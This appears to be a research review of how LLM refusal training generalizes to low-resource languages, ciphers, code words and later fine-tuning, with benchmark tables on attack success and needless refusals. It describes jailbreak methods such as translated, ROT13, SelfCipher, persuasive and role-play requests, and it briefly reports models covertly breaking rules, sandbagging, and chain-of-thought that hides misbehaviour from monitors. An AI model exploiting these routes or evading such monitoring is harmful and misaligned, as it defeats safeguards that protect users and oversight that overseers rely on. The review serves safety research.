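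Ivanova tested one model, using machine-translated requests. Ivanova had no native fluency in any of the three new languages, so checked the translations through knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. A bad translation may have removed a request's harmful meaning, leaving less reason for refusal. The number of speakers poorly predicts how often the model complies. Yoruba has about 47 million native speakers and Belarusian about 5 million, yet the model complied far more often in Yoruba. Belarusian probably benefits from its closeness to Russian, which is common in training data.

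*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) supports the same conclusion with evidence from individual neurons, the units whose activity makes up a layer's output. The researchers looked for neurons in each language that respond very differently to harmful and harmless requests. They measured the overlap between two languages as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was larger among widely used languages and smaller for low-resource ones. Amplifying the English set reduced harmful answers in several languages, but by very different amounts.

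Liang and colleagues then calculated a small edit to the weights that makes harmful requests in other languages activate the English safety neurons, while changing the response to harmless requests as little as possible. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers to 313 requests fell from 39 to 9 in Japanese, from 48 to 24 in Hebrew and from 98 to 60 in Bengali. On a small Llama model, the number in Hebrew rose from 39 to 46. Applying the edit after a form of multilingual safety training left only 11 harmful answers on Qwen2.5-7B in each of Hebrew and Bengali. So redirecting requests to the English mechanism helps only partly when a language shares little of it, and training does more.

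### One set of requests in 60 languages

The largest test of such training is MSafeTemp, a dataset from ETH Zurich. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (*How I Aligned Your Model*, 2026) started with 2,500 English requests for training and testing, plus 200 from the standard benchmark HarmBench for testing only. They replaced the phrases that made each request harmful with labelled blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks in the target language. Some fillings restored the harm in general terms. Others used local groups, institutions or events. A third kind produced harmless requests with nearly the same wording as the harmful ones.

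This produced more than a million requests. The first set covers 44 languages, and the team trained on 2,000 of its original requests and held out 500. The HarmBench set covers 60 languages, 16 of which never appear in the training data. Language models did the translating, filling and checking, and another model judged the answers. The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully.

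Before any extra training, eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, differed widely on the HarmBench set:

| Model | Attack success, English | Attack success, translated | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
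| Apertus 8B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.3% | 1.9% | 25.1% |

A developer who had tested Olmo only in English would have thought it one of the safest of the eight models. Llama was more vulnerable in English than in translation on both sets of requests. Gemma's results depended on the set, and on the 500 held-back requests its attack success rate rose from 0.8% in English to 3.2% in translation. The English figures rest on only 200 original requests, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Apertus 70B did worse than Apertus 8B on translated requests, which agrees with the prediction by Wei and colleagues that larger models would not close the gap by themselves.

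GPT-OSS was safe in every language partly because it refused so many requests, including harmless ones. It refused 32% of the harmless counterparts in the HarmBench set and 45% of those in the other set. Qwen3.5 refused few of the harmless counterparts in the HarmBench set but 17% of those in the other. These figures probably overstate how often the models refuse harmless requests. Native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful.

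Refusals of harmless requests were also rarer in low-resource languages. Apertus 8B refused 20.9% of the harmless twins in English, 1.2% in Hausa and none in Yoruba. This matches the hidden-state results. In a language the model knows poorly, fewer requests of any kind reach the point where it refuses.

Tests can miss failures even within a single language. Neuwinger and colleagues found that counting only one filling per sentence missed about half of the sentences that failed with at least one filling. When the wording stayed the same, filling in local groups and events did not raise the overall failure rate, but it changed which requests failed, and many failed only in the local version. A developer who translates an English test set will therefore miss some problems that speakers of the target language would run into.

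### Training in 44 languages

The team then fine-tuned several models on refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests, and a large amount of general instruction data. A second stage used pairs of answers, mostly sampled from the fine-tuned model itself, and trained it to prefer the better one in each pair. Most of these pairs taught the model to answer harmless requests. On the HarmBench set, the results were as follows:

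| Model and stage | Attack success, other languages | Harmless twins refused, English | Harmless twins refused, other languages | School maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, original | 10.3% | 20.8% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| – after fine-tuning | 3.0% | 10.2% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| – after preference training | 1.4% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 15.9% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
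| – after fine-tuning | 1.7% | 6.4% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| – after preference training | 2.0% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, original | 21.5% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| – after fine-tuning | 4.3% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| – after preference training | 2.9% | 10.1% | 19.8% | 76.2% |

Attack success fell sharply in all three models. Apertus ended up refusing fewer harmless requests than before, so it had apparently learned to distinguish them better from harmful ones. Olmo became safer partly by refusing more of everything outside English. Its refusals of harmless counterparts to harmful requests stayed at about 10% in English but rose from 2.7% to 19.8% in the other languages. One would expect this if training had pushed all requests towards refusal in languages where the model is poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. However, many of the needless refusals after the first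 stage were partial or hedged answers, and counting only outright refusals removes most of the increase.

On OR-Bench, another test of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusals fell from 82.6% to 34.6% for Apertus and rose from 4.6% to 24.8% for Llama over the two stages. Neuwinger and colleagues judged about a fifth of the requests to be actually harmful, so a good model should refuse some of them. Llama and Apertus also lost a lot of their maths ability. The team suspects that the quality of its general instruction data caused this loss. If so, a developer with better data could avoid some of it.

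The 16 languages left out of training bear most directly on abilities that safety data does not cover. These are the average attack success rates before and after both stages of training:

| Model | 43 training languages besides English | 16 languages left out |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

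After training, the averages for the two groups differed by at most 1.2 percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to languages in which the models had received no safety examples from this dataset. This would be very hard to explain if refusal training taught only particular wordings.

For Apertus, attack success fell less in Zulu (from 12.4% to 9.7%) and Hausa (from 11.1% to 6.9%) than the average suggests. The other 14 languages left out of the training data averaged 1.4% after training, close to the 1.1% for the training languages. Yoruba and Swahili were in the training data, and the rate fell from 26.7% to 1.2% in Yoruba and from 13.9% to 1.4% in Swahili. Training in Swahili did little for Zulu, although the two languages are related.

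The training transferred even to languages with no close relatives in the training data. Apertus's rates fell from 13.7% to 1.7% in Basque and 1.3% in Georgian. Some of the other languages left out do have close relatives there, since Bosnian is almost the same as Croatian and Serbian, and Galician is close to Portuguese, but this similarity can't fully explain the transfer. How well the model already knows a language probably matters more than how closely that language resembles the training languages, which would also account for the weaker results in Zulu and Hausa.

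The nearest evidence for the Faroese example comes from Icelandic, the closest relative of Faroese among the languages left out. Attack success in Icelandic fell from 8.0–14.3% across the three models to 1.0–1.8% after training. If a model knows Faroese about as well as Icelandic, a developer could reasonably expect most of its refusals to carry over.

Training on a language does not guarantee a good result in it either. Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic, a training language, rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Two judges from another model family confirmed the main reductions but often disagreed with the original judge about individual answers. Speakers of 11 languages, ten of them European, checked the data, but none checked Zulu, Hausa or Amharic, where the results are most surprising and translation errors are most likely.

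Only the language was substantially new in this test. The HarmBench requests were not in the training data, but both sets were made by putting blanks in the text, translating it and filling the blanks, and both consisted of single messages about broadly similar harms. The models could also already read most of the 16 languages to some extent because of their broad pretraining. The experiment is therefore good evidence about refusal of a familiar harm in a language that safety training skipped, but much weaker evidence about a new kind of task, where the model may have no earlier refusal to carry over.

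### Training on English alone, or on all languages but one

If refusal is largely shared between languages, a developer might try to save effort by training only in English. Miao, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) with a method that changes less than 1% of a model's weights. They looked for "safety pathways", which are connections between neurons in neighbouring layers that become active together on harmful requests or influence one another. English and the other languages shared a small part of these pathways. Disabling the shared part in Llama 3.1 raised the share of harmful answers on one test from 31% to 53%, while disabling an equally large random selection made almost no difference.

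They then trained only the weights belonging to the English pathways. On Gemma 2 9B, the average attack success rates over five languages, including English, were:

| Training data | AdvBench-x | MultiJail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.80% | 12.32% |
| English only | 1.16% | 3.87% |
| English and other languages | 0.19% | 2.29% |

Training on English examples alone reduced the rate by about 69% on both tests. Adding the other languages increased the reduction to 95% on AdvBench-x and 81% on MultiJail. Adding them helped more on Qwen3-8B, where the MultiJail rate was 23.4% after training in English alone and 8.3% after joint training. The paper gives two different starting rates for that model, one above and one below 23.4%, so it is unclear whether training in English alone lowered the rate.

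In another experiment, Miao and colleagues trained Gemma on all but one of their languages and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali. The average rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Korean improved most proportionally, from 10.2% to 1.9%, and Nepali fell from 13.7% to 2.9%. Bengali improved less, from 13.0% to 7.3%. Gemma's starting rates differ between the two experiments even for the same language and test, so results are comparable only within each experiment.

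The method did not cause many needless refusals. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen.

MSafeTemp and this study used different data, judges and training methods, but both found that safety training in many languages protects a language left out of the training. Training in English alone also protects it, but less reliably. A developer who cannot cover every language should therefore still cover a varied selection. This probably matters most for languages that a model knows only moderately well, since the results for Zulu, Hausa and Bengali were the weakest.

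### Answers that neither refuse nor help

A model that fails to refuse a harmful request in a language it barely knows may still give a useless answer. In Ivanova's experiment, Qwen2.5 complied with 24% of the harmful requests in Belarusian, but only 16% of them counted as successful attacks. By that stricter measure, about a third of the answers that did not refuse were not harmful.

The difference seems to be much larger in Yoruba. Both Wang and colleagues and Neuwinger and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B. The first team counted every answer that was not a refusal, and the second counted only harmful answers:

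| Language | Did not refuse (Wang and colleagues) | Answered harmfully (Neuwinger and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.9% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 30.7% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 20.4% |

The second column is presumably higher for English and Thai because the two studies used different requests and judges. But those differences would not explain why the figure for Yoruba alone falls by three-quarters. The most likely reason is that many of Llama's answers in Yoruba were confused, irrelevant or too vague to help. The high rates for Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik therefore measure how often refusal fails, and probably overstate how much harm would follow.

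The risk that a model gives useful help with a harmful request is the chance that it fails to refuse multiplied by the chance that its answer is then useful. Suppose a model fails to refuse 5% of harmful requests in English, and 90% of those answers are useful. In a language it barely knows, it fails to refuse 90%, but only 5% of those answers are useful. In both languages, 4.5% of harmful requests get useful help. Better training data could then raise the useful share in the second language to 50%. If refusals did not improve as well, 45% of harmful requests in that language would get useful help.

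MSafeTemp contains some evidence that the middle of this range is the most dangerous. Before the extra training, Olmo 3 7B had an attack success rate of 1.3% in English, 38.6% in Korean and 35.0% in Slovak. In Welsh and Armenian, which have far less text online, the rates were 4.1% and 5.4%. Olmo's Korean is probably good enough for it to give a harmful answer but not to refuse reliably, and its Welsh is too poor for either. It is less likely that Olmo recognises harm better in Welsh than in Korean. A developer who sees a low rate in Welsh should check whether the model is refusing or is just unable to give a harmful answer, because a later version with better Welsh could behave as Olmo does in Korean.

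## Unfamiliar encodings and code words, and reasoning from written rules

There are 26! (about 4 × 10²⁶) ways to rearrange the alphabet, and each gives a simple substitution cipher. A developer who wrote one safety example for each cipher, at a million examples a second, would need about 13 trillion years. Developers therefore can't cover every encoding individually, though they could conceivably cover every language, since there are only a few thousand.

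The usual reply is that an encoding matters only if the model can decode it, because a model can't usefully help with a request it can't read. Models also don't learn 4 × 10²⁶ ciphers one by one. A model may know a few common ones from pretraining text, such as ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but for the rest it needs a general procedure, such as replacing each letter according to a key in the prompt. The procedure produces the same plain text whichever cipher the user picks. If refusal depends on that plain text, learning to refuse a request once covers every cipher the model can decode, including those nobody has thought of.

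Some notation shows where this reply could fail. Let x be the request as the user typed it, D(x) the decoded request, and R the model's learned test for harm. A useful answer always depends on D(x), so the developer wants refusal to depend on R(D(x)). But ordinary refusal training uses plain requests, for which x and D(x) are identical, so a model could learn either R(x) or R(D(x)) from the same data. Two models could therefore refuse exactly the same training requests and behave quite differently on the first encoded one.

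The results on languages suggest that models learn something in between, since the refusal direction found in English works well in some languages and poorly in others. Developers can train for the second outcome directly. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* describes an extra training objective that makes a model's hidden states for the same request point in the same direction across languages. It requires translated requests but no translated answers, and it improved safety in several languages at once with limited effect on general usefulness. Developers could pair plain requests with encoded ones in the same way, but they would have to test whether the benefit extends to ciphers left out of the pairs.

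Code words are harder than ciphers because no procedure turns a code word into its meaning. The model can understand one only if it has learned the association, perhaps from a handful of forum posts, and the developer may not know the association exists.

### A code word the developer did not know

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested this situation directly in *Modal Aphasia*. They used Janus-Pro, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights that handles text and images, and imagined a developer who wants it never to draw feet. Feet were a harmless stand-in for images a real developer would want to block.

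In the first of two training stages, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 50 photographs of feet so that it would draw feet when asked for "secondary balance units". They chose this expression because it had fewer than ten Google results. They mixed in 32 other images for every photograph of feet so that the model would not forget how to draw anything else.

In the second stage, they acted as a developer who had never heard of the expression. They trained the model on 110 requests for pictures of feet, some deliberately misspelled, each paired with a refusal. They also included 110 requests for harmless pictures, each paired with an agreement to draw the picture. Both stages changed only the part of the model that processes language.

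The researchers then sent the model four requests, 512 times each, two using the ordinary word and two using the rare expression. It refused 89% of the requests with the ordinary word and 24% of those with the rare expression. It never refused a harmless request. When they made the model skip deciding whether to refuse and start drawing, it still produced recognisable feet, so refusal training had not removed the ability.

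Aerni and colleagues ran the experiment three times with different random starting points, and the results varied widely around the 24% average. Two of the three models never refused the rare expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. All three refused the ordinary word most of the time. A developer who tested only the ordinary word would have had little reason to prefer one model to another, although only one had mostly learned the intended lesson. Aerni and colleagues point out that developers cannot test for this difference if they do not know the expression.

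The rest of the paper offers an explanation that poses a problem for the reply about decoded meaning. The researchers taught two models to draw 600 invented people from their names. The models drew the right eye colour, hair and accessories for most names. On written multiple-choice questions about the same people, they did barely better than guessing, which would be right about 20% of the time. ChatGPT-5, a commercial model, showed a similar gap when it drew nine famous film posters from memory. Its pictures failed about 6% of the items on a checklist, while its written descriptions failed 45%.

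A model can therefore act on a name without being able to put its meaning into words. In that case, R has no usable D(x). The model turns the code word into a picture, but the meaning never reaches the part of the process that determines whether the model refuses.

The experiment with feet also has a simpler explanation. With only 110 refusals on a single subject, the model may just have learned to react to the word "feet" and its misspellings. Aerni and colleagues report no test of whether Janus-Pro could define "secondary balance units". Jain and colleagues got a similar result with text alone, when their small models failed to refuse tasks under a second name that the safety data had left out. More varied safety data might have produced a broader refusal in both cases. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model can refuse known wordings at a high rate but almost never refuse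 an unknown one.

### Teaching the rules as well as the examples

Ordinary refusal training makes a model work out the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of the rules directly and train it to consult them before answering. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models, which write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

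OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. It then collects requests and labels each with a safety category, such as illegal behaviour. For each request, it puts the relevant part of its written safety policy into the system prompt, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Because the policy is in the prompt, the model tends to refer to the rules as it reasons. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.

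Next, OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts, so each remaining example consists of a request, reasoning that refers to the policy, and an answer. In the supervised stage, OpenAI fine-tunes the model on these examples. The model has to produce the same reasoning without seeing the policy, so it has to learn what the policy contains as well as how to apply it.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the policy scores the model's answers to further requests. According to the full paper's introduction, as reproduced in the Chinese commentary *LLMs之o3*, the supervised stage gives the model a strong starting point and reinforcement learning refines its reasoning.

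No person writes or labels an answer at any stage. The introduction presents this as an advantage that grows as models improve, because fewer people are qualified to judge their answers. This matters for abilities nobody has elicited, since human raters may be least prepared to judge those.

Earlier methods also used written rules, but only to decide which answers to reward. They trained the model on the resulting labels and never included the rules in its training data.

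OpenAI illustrates the method with an encoded request to o1, the first model in the series. A user asked in ROT13 how a pornographic website could take payments that the police couldn't trace. The request came with instructions to answer in plain text and not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message letter by letter into English. It then noted that the user wanted to avoid law enforcement, compared this with the policy on helping people break the law, and concluded that it should refuse, which it did in one sentence.

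In its written reasoning, the model turns x into D(x), in ordinary English, before it applies its test for harm, as the reply to the counting argument requires. The model is then refusing a sentence that resembles the safety data, whichever cipher the user chose. This could in principle work for all 4 × 10²⁶ alphabets, as long as the model decodes the request in writing and then checks the result.

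A single example shows that this can happen, but not how often. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. It also reported strong generalization to safety scenarios outside the training data, but the announcement gives no figures for this. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the results but pointed out that people had designed the test prompts against models that did not reason this way. Prompts designed against o1 might have succeeded more often.

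*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* later measured how far the method generalizes for a different kind of behaviour, covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Its 26 evaluations differed substantially from the training data and covered more than 180 environments. Deliberative alignment reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%, though further searching still found misbehaviour. The reduction is strong evidence that rules learned in one setting can carry over to another, but none of these tasks required the model to decode anything.

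BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* compared ways of preparing safety examples for a reasoning model, and found that translating both the requests and the reasoning gave better results than safety training in English alone. The experiment covered one model and five languages and relied on an automated judge, so it only weakly suggests that a model may not apply English reasoning equally well to requests in every language.

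Deliberative alignment is better suited to unfamiliar forms of request than to unfamiliar harms. Mowshowitz described it as a good way to prevent mistakes within a fixed written framework. If a user asks for help with a known harm in an unknown cipher, the existing policy covers the request once the model has decoded it. But a new ability could make possible a new kind of harm that the policy may not cover. Better decoding would not help in that case, because the model would have to extend its existing rules. One alternative is to train for general traits. In a 2026 post on its alignment blog, OpenAI reported that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic conversations improved behaviour on seemingly unrelated safety tests, and that the improvement persisted when researchers tried to steer the models towards harm.

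### Safety knowledge that refusal training fails to call up

If a model trained on plain refusals fails to refuse a disguised request, it may be unable to recognise the harm. It may also be able to recognise it but fail to use that ability. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, tried to find out which. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who compared refusal directions.)

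They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 harmless requests with helpful answers. They tested it on ordinary harmful requests and on several kinds of disguised request that the training data did not contain. The usual test looks at the model's single most likely answer. The researchers also sampled many answers to each request and counted a failure only if a classifier judged every one of them unsafe. The table gives the attack success rate for this model and for one that they trained to reason about safety first:

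| Test | Refusal training, most likely answer | Refusal training, 8 samples | Refusal training, 64 samples | Reasoning training, most likely answer | Reasoning training, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful requests | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts collected online | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| SelfCipher | 58.0% | 34.0% | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded requests | 50.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% | 17.0% | 3.0% |
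| Persuasive requests | 92.0% | 64.0% | 32.0% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

The refusal-trained model did well on ordinary harmful requests and badly on all the others, but with 64 samples it produced at least one safe answer to most of the requests it had failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model already knows enough about safety but that refusal training does not reliably bring this knowledge out, which in effect treats safe behaviour as a latent capability.

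The conclusion is plausible, but the sampling test is easy to pass. If a model answers a request safely only 5% of the time, roughly at random, the chance of at least one safe answer is 34% in 8 independent samples and 96% in 64. Much of the improvement from taking more samples would therefore occur even if the model had only a slight tendency to refuse. The test also counts a confused answer as safe if the classifier finds nothing harmful in it. Still, it does show that the model can produce safe answers, so training can reinforce them.

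More refusal examples did not reliably solve the problem. The researchers also trained on a smaller set, with 800 harmful and 2,500 harmless requests. Moving from the small set to the large one reduced the 8B model's failure rate on reworded requests from 66% to 50%, but raised it from 31.5% to 45.5% on the prompts collected online, from 50% to 58% on SelfCipher and from 84% to 92% on persuasive requests. This result is discouraging for developers who hope to cover unknown forms by collecting more examples of known ones.

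A larger model did not reliably help either. A 70-billion-weight version of Llama, trained on refusals from the large set, failed on 94.5% of the SelfCipher requests and 70% of those collected online, more often than the small model did. It did better than the small model on the reworded and persuasive requests. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers adjusted all the weights of the small model but used a lighter form of fine-tuning for the large one.

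To explain the pattern, Wang and colleagues borrow an informal inequality from research on how models cope with unfamiliar data:

error on new requests ≤ error on training requests + d + λ

Here d is the distance between the model's hidden states for familiar and unfamiliar harmful requests, and λ is the remaining error from the model's limits. Refusal training makes the first term small but does little to reduce d, because a short, uniform refusal is so easy to learn that the model can rely on superficial features of the training requests. In plots of the hidden states, ordinary harmful requests were separate from harmless ones, while disguised requests were mixed in with the harmless ones. Ivanova's Tajik and Bashkir requests showed the same pattern.

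### Training a model to reason before it refuses

Their remedy resembles deliberative alignment, but its written guidelines mostly describe how the model should think, such as by breaking the problem into steps and considering several approaches. An extended set also covers the user's intent, the role the user has given the model and whether the subject is culturally sensitive.

The researchers put these guidelines before each harmful request and had GPT-4o write out its reasoning and a final answer. One model checked whether the reasoning followed the guidelines, and another checked whether the answer was a refusal. The researchers kept the examples that passed both checks, deleted the guidelines from the requests, and fine-tuned Llama on these edited examples. The trained model writes its reasoning first, and the user sees only the final answer.

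On the four kinds of disguised request, the average failure rate of the models' most likely answers fell from 61% to 16% for the 8B model and from 69% to 15% for the 70B model. In the plots, disguised requests were now closer to ordinary harmful ones and separate from harmless ones, as expected from the inequality.

Results on SelfCipher improved most, from 58% to 0% for the small model and from 94.5% to 0% for the large one. Despite its name, SelfCipher leaves the request in readable language, so this is evidence about how the models handle an unfamiliar framing, and little evidence that reasoning solves the problem of encodings.

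An experiment on parts of the method shows that a model can reason readably and accurately about harm and still give an unsafe answer. One version of the model scored the safety of each reasoning step from 0 to 1 but had no instruction to use the scores. In one case, it scored its own draft 0.0, called the content extremely harmful, and then produced a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues added a final step in which the model had to look up its lowest score and base its answer on that. Among models trained on the small dataset, failures on the prompts collected online fell from 30% with reasoning alone to 11% with scores and 4.5% with the final step.

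The quality of the examples also mattered a lot. When a smaller reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, rather than GPT-4o, wrote them, the trained model failed on 18% of even the ordinary harmful requests. Adding the extended guidelines cut the failure rate to 2%.

Written guidelines can also help after training. On another kind of disguised request, the small reasoning-trained model at first failed 68% of the time and the large one 58%. The researchers noticed that most of the successful requests placed the model in an invented role or scenario. When they added a guideline about this to the prompt, without retraining, the failure rates fell to 14% and 4%. The same guideline made no difference to the small refusal-trained model, which failed 96% of the time either way, and lowered the large one's rate only from 94% to 84%. Training a model to reason from guidelines may therefore make it easier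 to correct later, although someone has to discover the failure first.

Reasoning training increased needless refusals only slightly. On the harmless requests in XSTest, the reasoning-trained model scored 92%, compared with 95% for the standard Llama 3 8B and 88% for GPT-4o. Its average on tests of coding, maths and tool use was slightly higher than the refusal-trained model's.

### Unsafe answers that survive the training

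Reasoning about rules does not fully replace a model's earlier habits. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) applied deliberative alignment to six small and medium-sized models (0.5 to 14 billion weights). Seven stronger reasoning models wrote the training examples.

A larger or safer teacher did not always produce a safer student. A weak teacher could also greatly reduce a student's performance. A student with 14 billion weights lost about half of its performance on tests of maths and general knowledge after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

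The students still gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests, even after learning to reason in the teacher's style. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each request. For many of the requests that a student had failed on a single attempt, more than half of the eight answers were safe. This is stronger evidence of usable safety knowledge than one safe answer in 64.

A majority of safe answers is weak evidence of safety in practice, because users can try again. If a model answers a harmful request safely in five of eight samples on average, a user who asks three times has about a 76% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. A developer needs a model that refuses such requests nearly every time.

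The researchers then looked for a way to tell the safe answers from the unsafe ones without an outside judge. Choosing the answer that the model was most certain of raised the attack success rate on three sets of harmful requests by between 46% and 87% relative to its original value. The students were apparently more certain of their unsafe answers than of their safe ones.

A comparison with the original model worked better. For each request and answer, the researchers took the hidden state h of the trained student at the last token and the corresponding hidden state h₀ of the same model before training. They measured how closely the two pointed in the same direction:

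s = (h · h₀) / (|h| |h₀|)

A value near 1 means training barely changed how the model represents that text. Unsafe answers tended to have higher values than safe ones. Choosing the answer with the lowest value from eight reduced the attack success rate by 28%, 31% and 35% of its original value on the three sets, while choosing at random made almost no difference. After reinforcement learning, the second stage of deliberative alignment, the same selection still reduced the rate by 22%, 35% and 48%, so that stage had not removed the problem either.

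Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model and persists despite the new reasoning. Their measurements fit that account but do not establish the cause, because an answer that complies may resemble the original model's style for reasons unrelated to safety. The selection also reduced performance by about 8% on maths and 11% on general knowledge, and it requires eight answers for every request. OpenAI's models are much stronger than these students and learned from their own reasoning, so they may retain less of their earlier behaviour.

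The finding is still a warning about abilities that nobody has elicited. After training, the model remains able to respond to a strange request as the original model would have, and it may do so where it fails to apply the new reasoning.

### Decoding without written reasoning

Deliberative alignment has an obvious advantage on encoded requests if the model must write out the decoded text before it can answer. This was roughly true when o1 appeared. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* called the chain of thought in models of that time "load-bearing", meaning the models could not think as well without it.

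Newer models may depend less on written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Similarly, OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. An earlier study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, and that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes a worry among researchers that changes in training, data or scale could erode that monitorability.

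These studies examine whether an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. They did not measure how often models refuse encoded requests, so any consequence for refusal is an inference. The inference is that, as pretraining improves, a model may come to read a common cipher directly, as it already reads Spanish. It would then no longer need to write out the plain text that prompted o1 to refuse.

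If the model decodes the request silently but still writes out what the user wants and which rule applies, the check would work much as before. If it writes out none of this and goes straight to an answer, refusal would depend only on the hidden states, and specifically on whether the decoded request activates the same refusal mechanism as a plain one.

The results on languages suggest that a cipher common in pretraining text may behave like German, with hidden states close enough to those of English requests for refusals to carry over. A rarer cipher may behave like Korean did for Olmo, which could give harmful answers but did not reliably refuse. A model that is just learning to read a cipher silently would probably go through a similar stage, so better pretraining could weaken refusals for a while, even if it eventually strengthens them.

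Before release, a developer can test whether a model's refusals extend to encodings it can read. The developer first asks harmless questions in an encoding, with written reasoning switched off, to see whether the model can decode it silently. They then send encoded harmful requests under the same conditions and compare the refusal rate with that for plain requests. If the model answers the harmless questions correctly but refuses encoded harmful requests less often than plain ones, its refusals do not fully extend to an encoding it can read.

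Substitution ciphers have too many possible alphabets to list, but a developer can test a random sample of them, supplying the key with each request. If the model failed to refuse requests in 1% of these ciphers, a sample of 300 would contain no failures only about 5% of the time. Finding no failures in 300 is therefore good evidence that the true failure rate is below 1%, at least for the requests in the test. Code words can't be sampled this way because nobody has a list of the associations a model has learned.

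## Skills a model learns after its safety training

A model that cannot read Faroese when its safety training ends may gain that ability later. A company can fine-tune the model on Faroese newspapers, a user can paste a grammar into the prompt, or a developer can connect the model to translation software. Only fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the risk of weakening its refusals differs between these routes.

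### What each route changes

Further training changes the weights that produce refusals, so it can weaken a model's refusals even if nobody intends it to. Many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes fewer computing resources than full training. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of numbers to add to them. The model runs on the sum, so its refusals can still change.

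In a well-known 2024 example of in-context learning, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and several hundred example sentences in Kalamang. Fewer than 200 people speak this language of western New Guinea, and almost no Kalamang text exists online. With these materials in its prompt, the model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied them.

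Google's test measured translation, not refusal. Reading a grammar cannot damage the refusal mechanism, but a harmful request in Kalamang may fail to activate it, as happens with languages the model knows poorly from pretraining. A developer could test this, as with ciphers, by giving the model a short grammar and dictionary of an invented language, which cannot have appeared in its pretraining data.

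A new tool also doesn't change the model's weights, but it changes what the model's output can do. Suppose a chatbot that refuses to explain how to stalk someone later gets access to a people-search service. It could then cause harm through a series of ordinary-looking searches, none of which resembles the requests in its refusal training. Other tools pose less of a problem. If software translates a Faroese request into English before the model reads it, the model should refuse about as reliably as it does in English. Developers often fine-tune a model to use a tool, as with Toolformer, which adds the risks of further training.

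### How harmless training weakens refusal

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two safety-trained models on everyday instructions and answers with no harmful content. They then measured attack success on a standard set of harmful requests:

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
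| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

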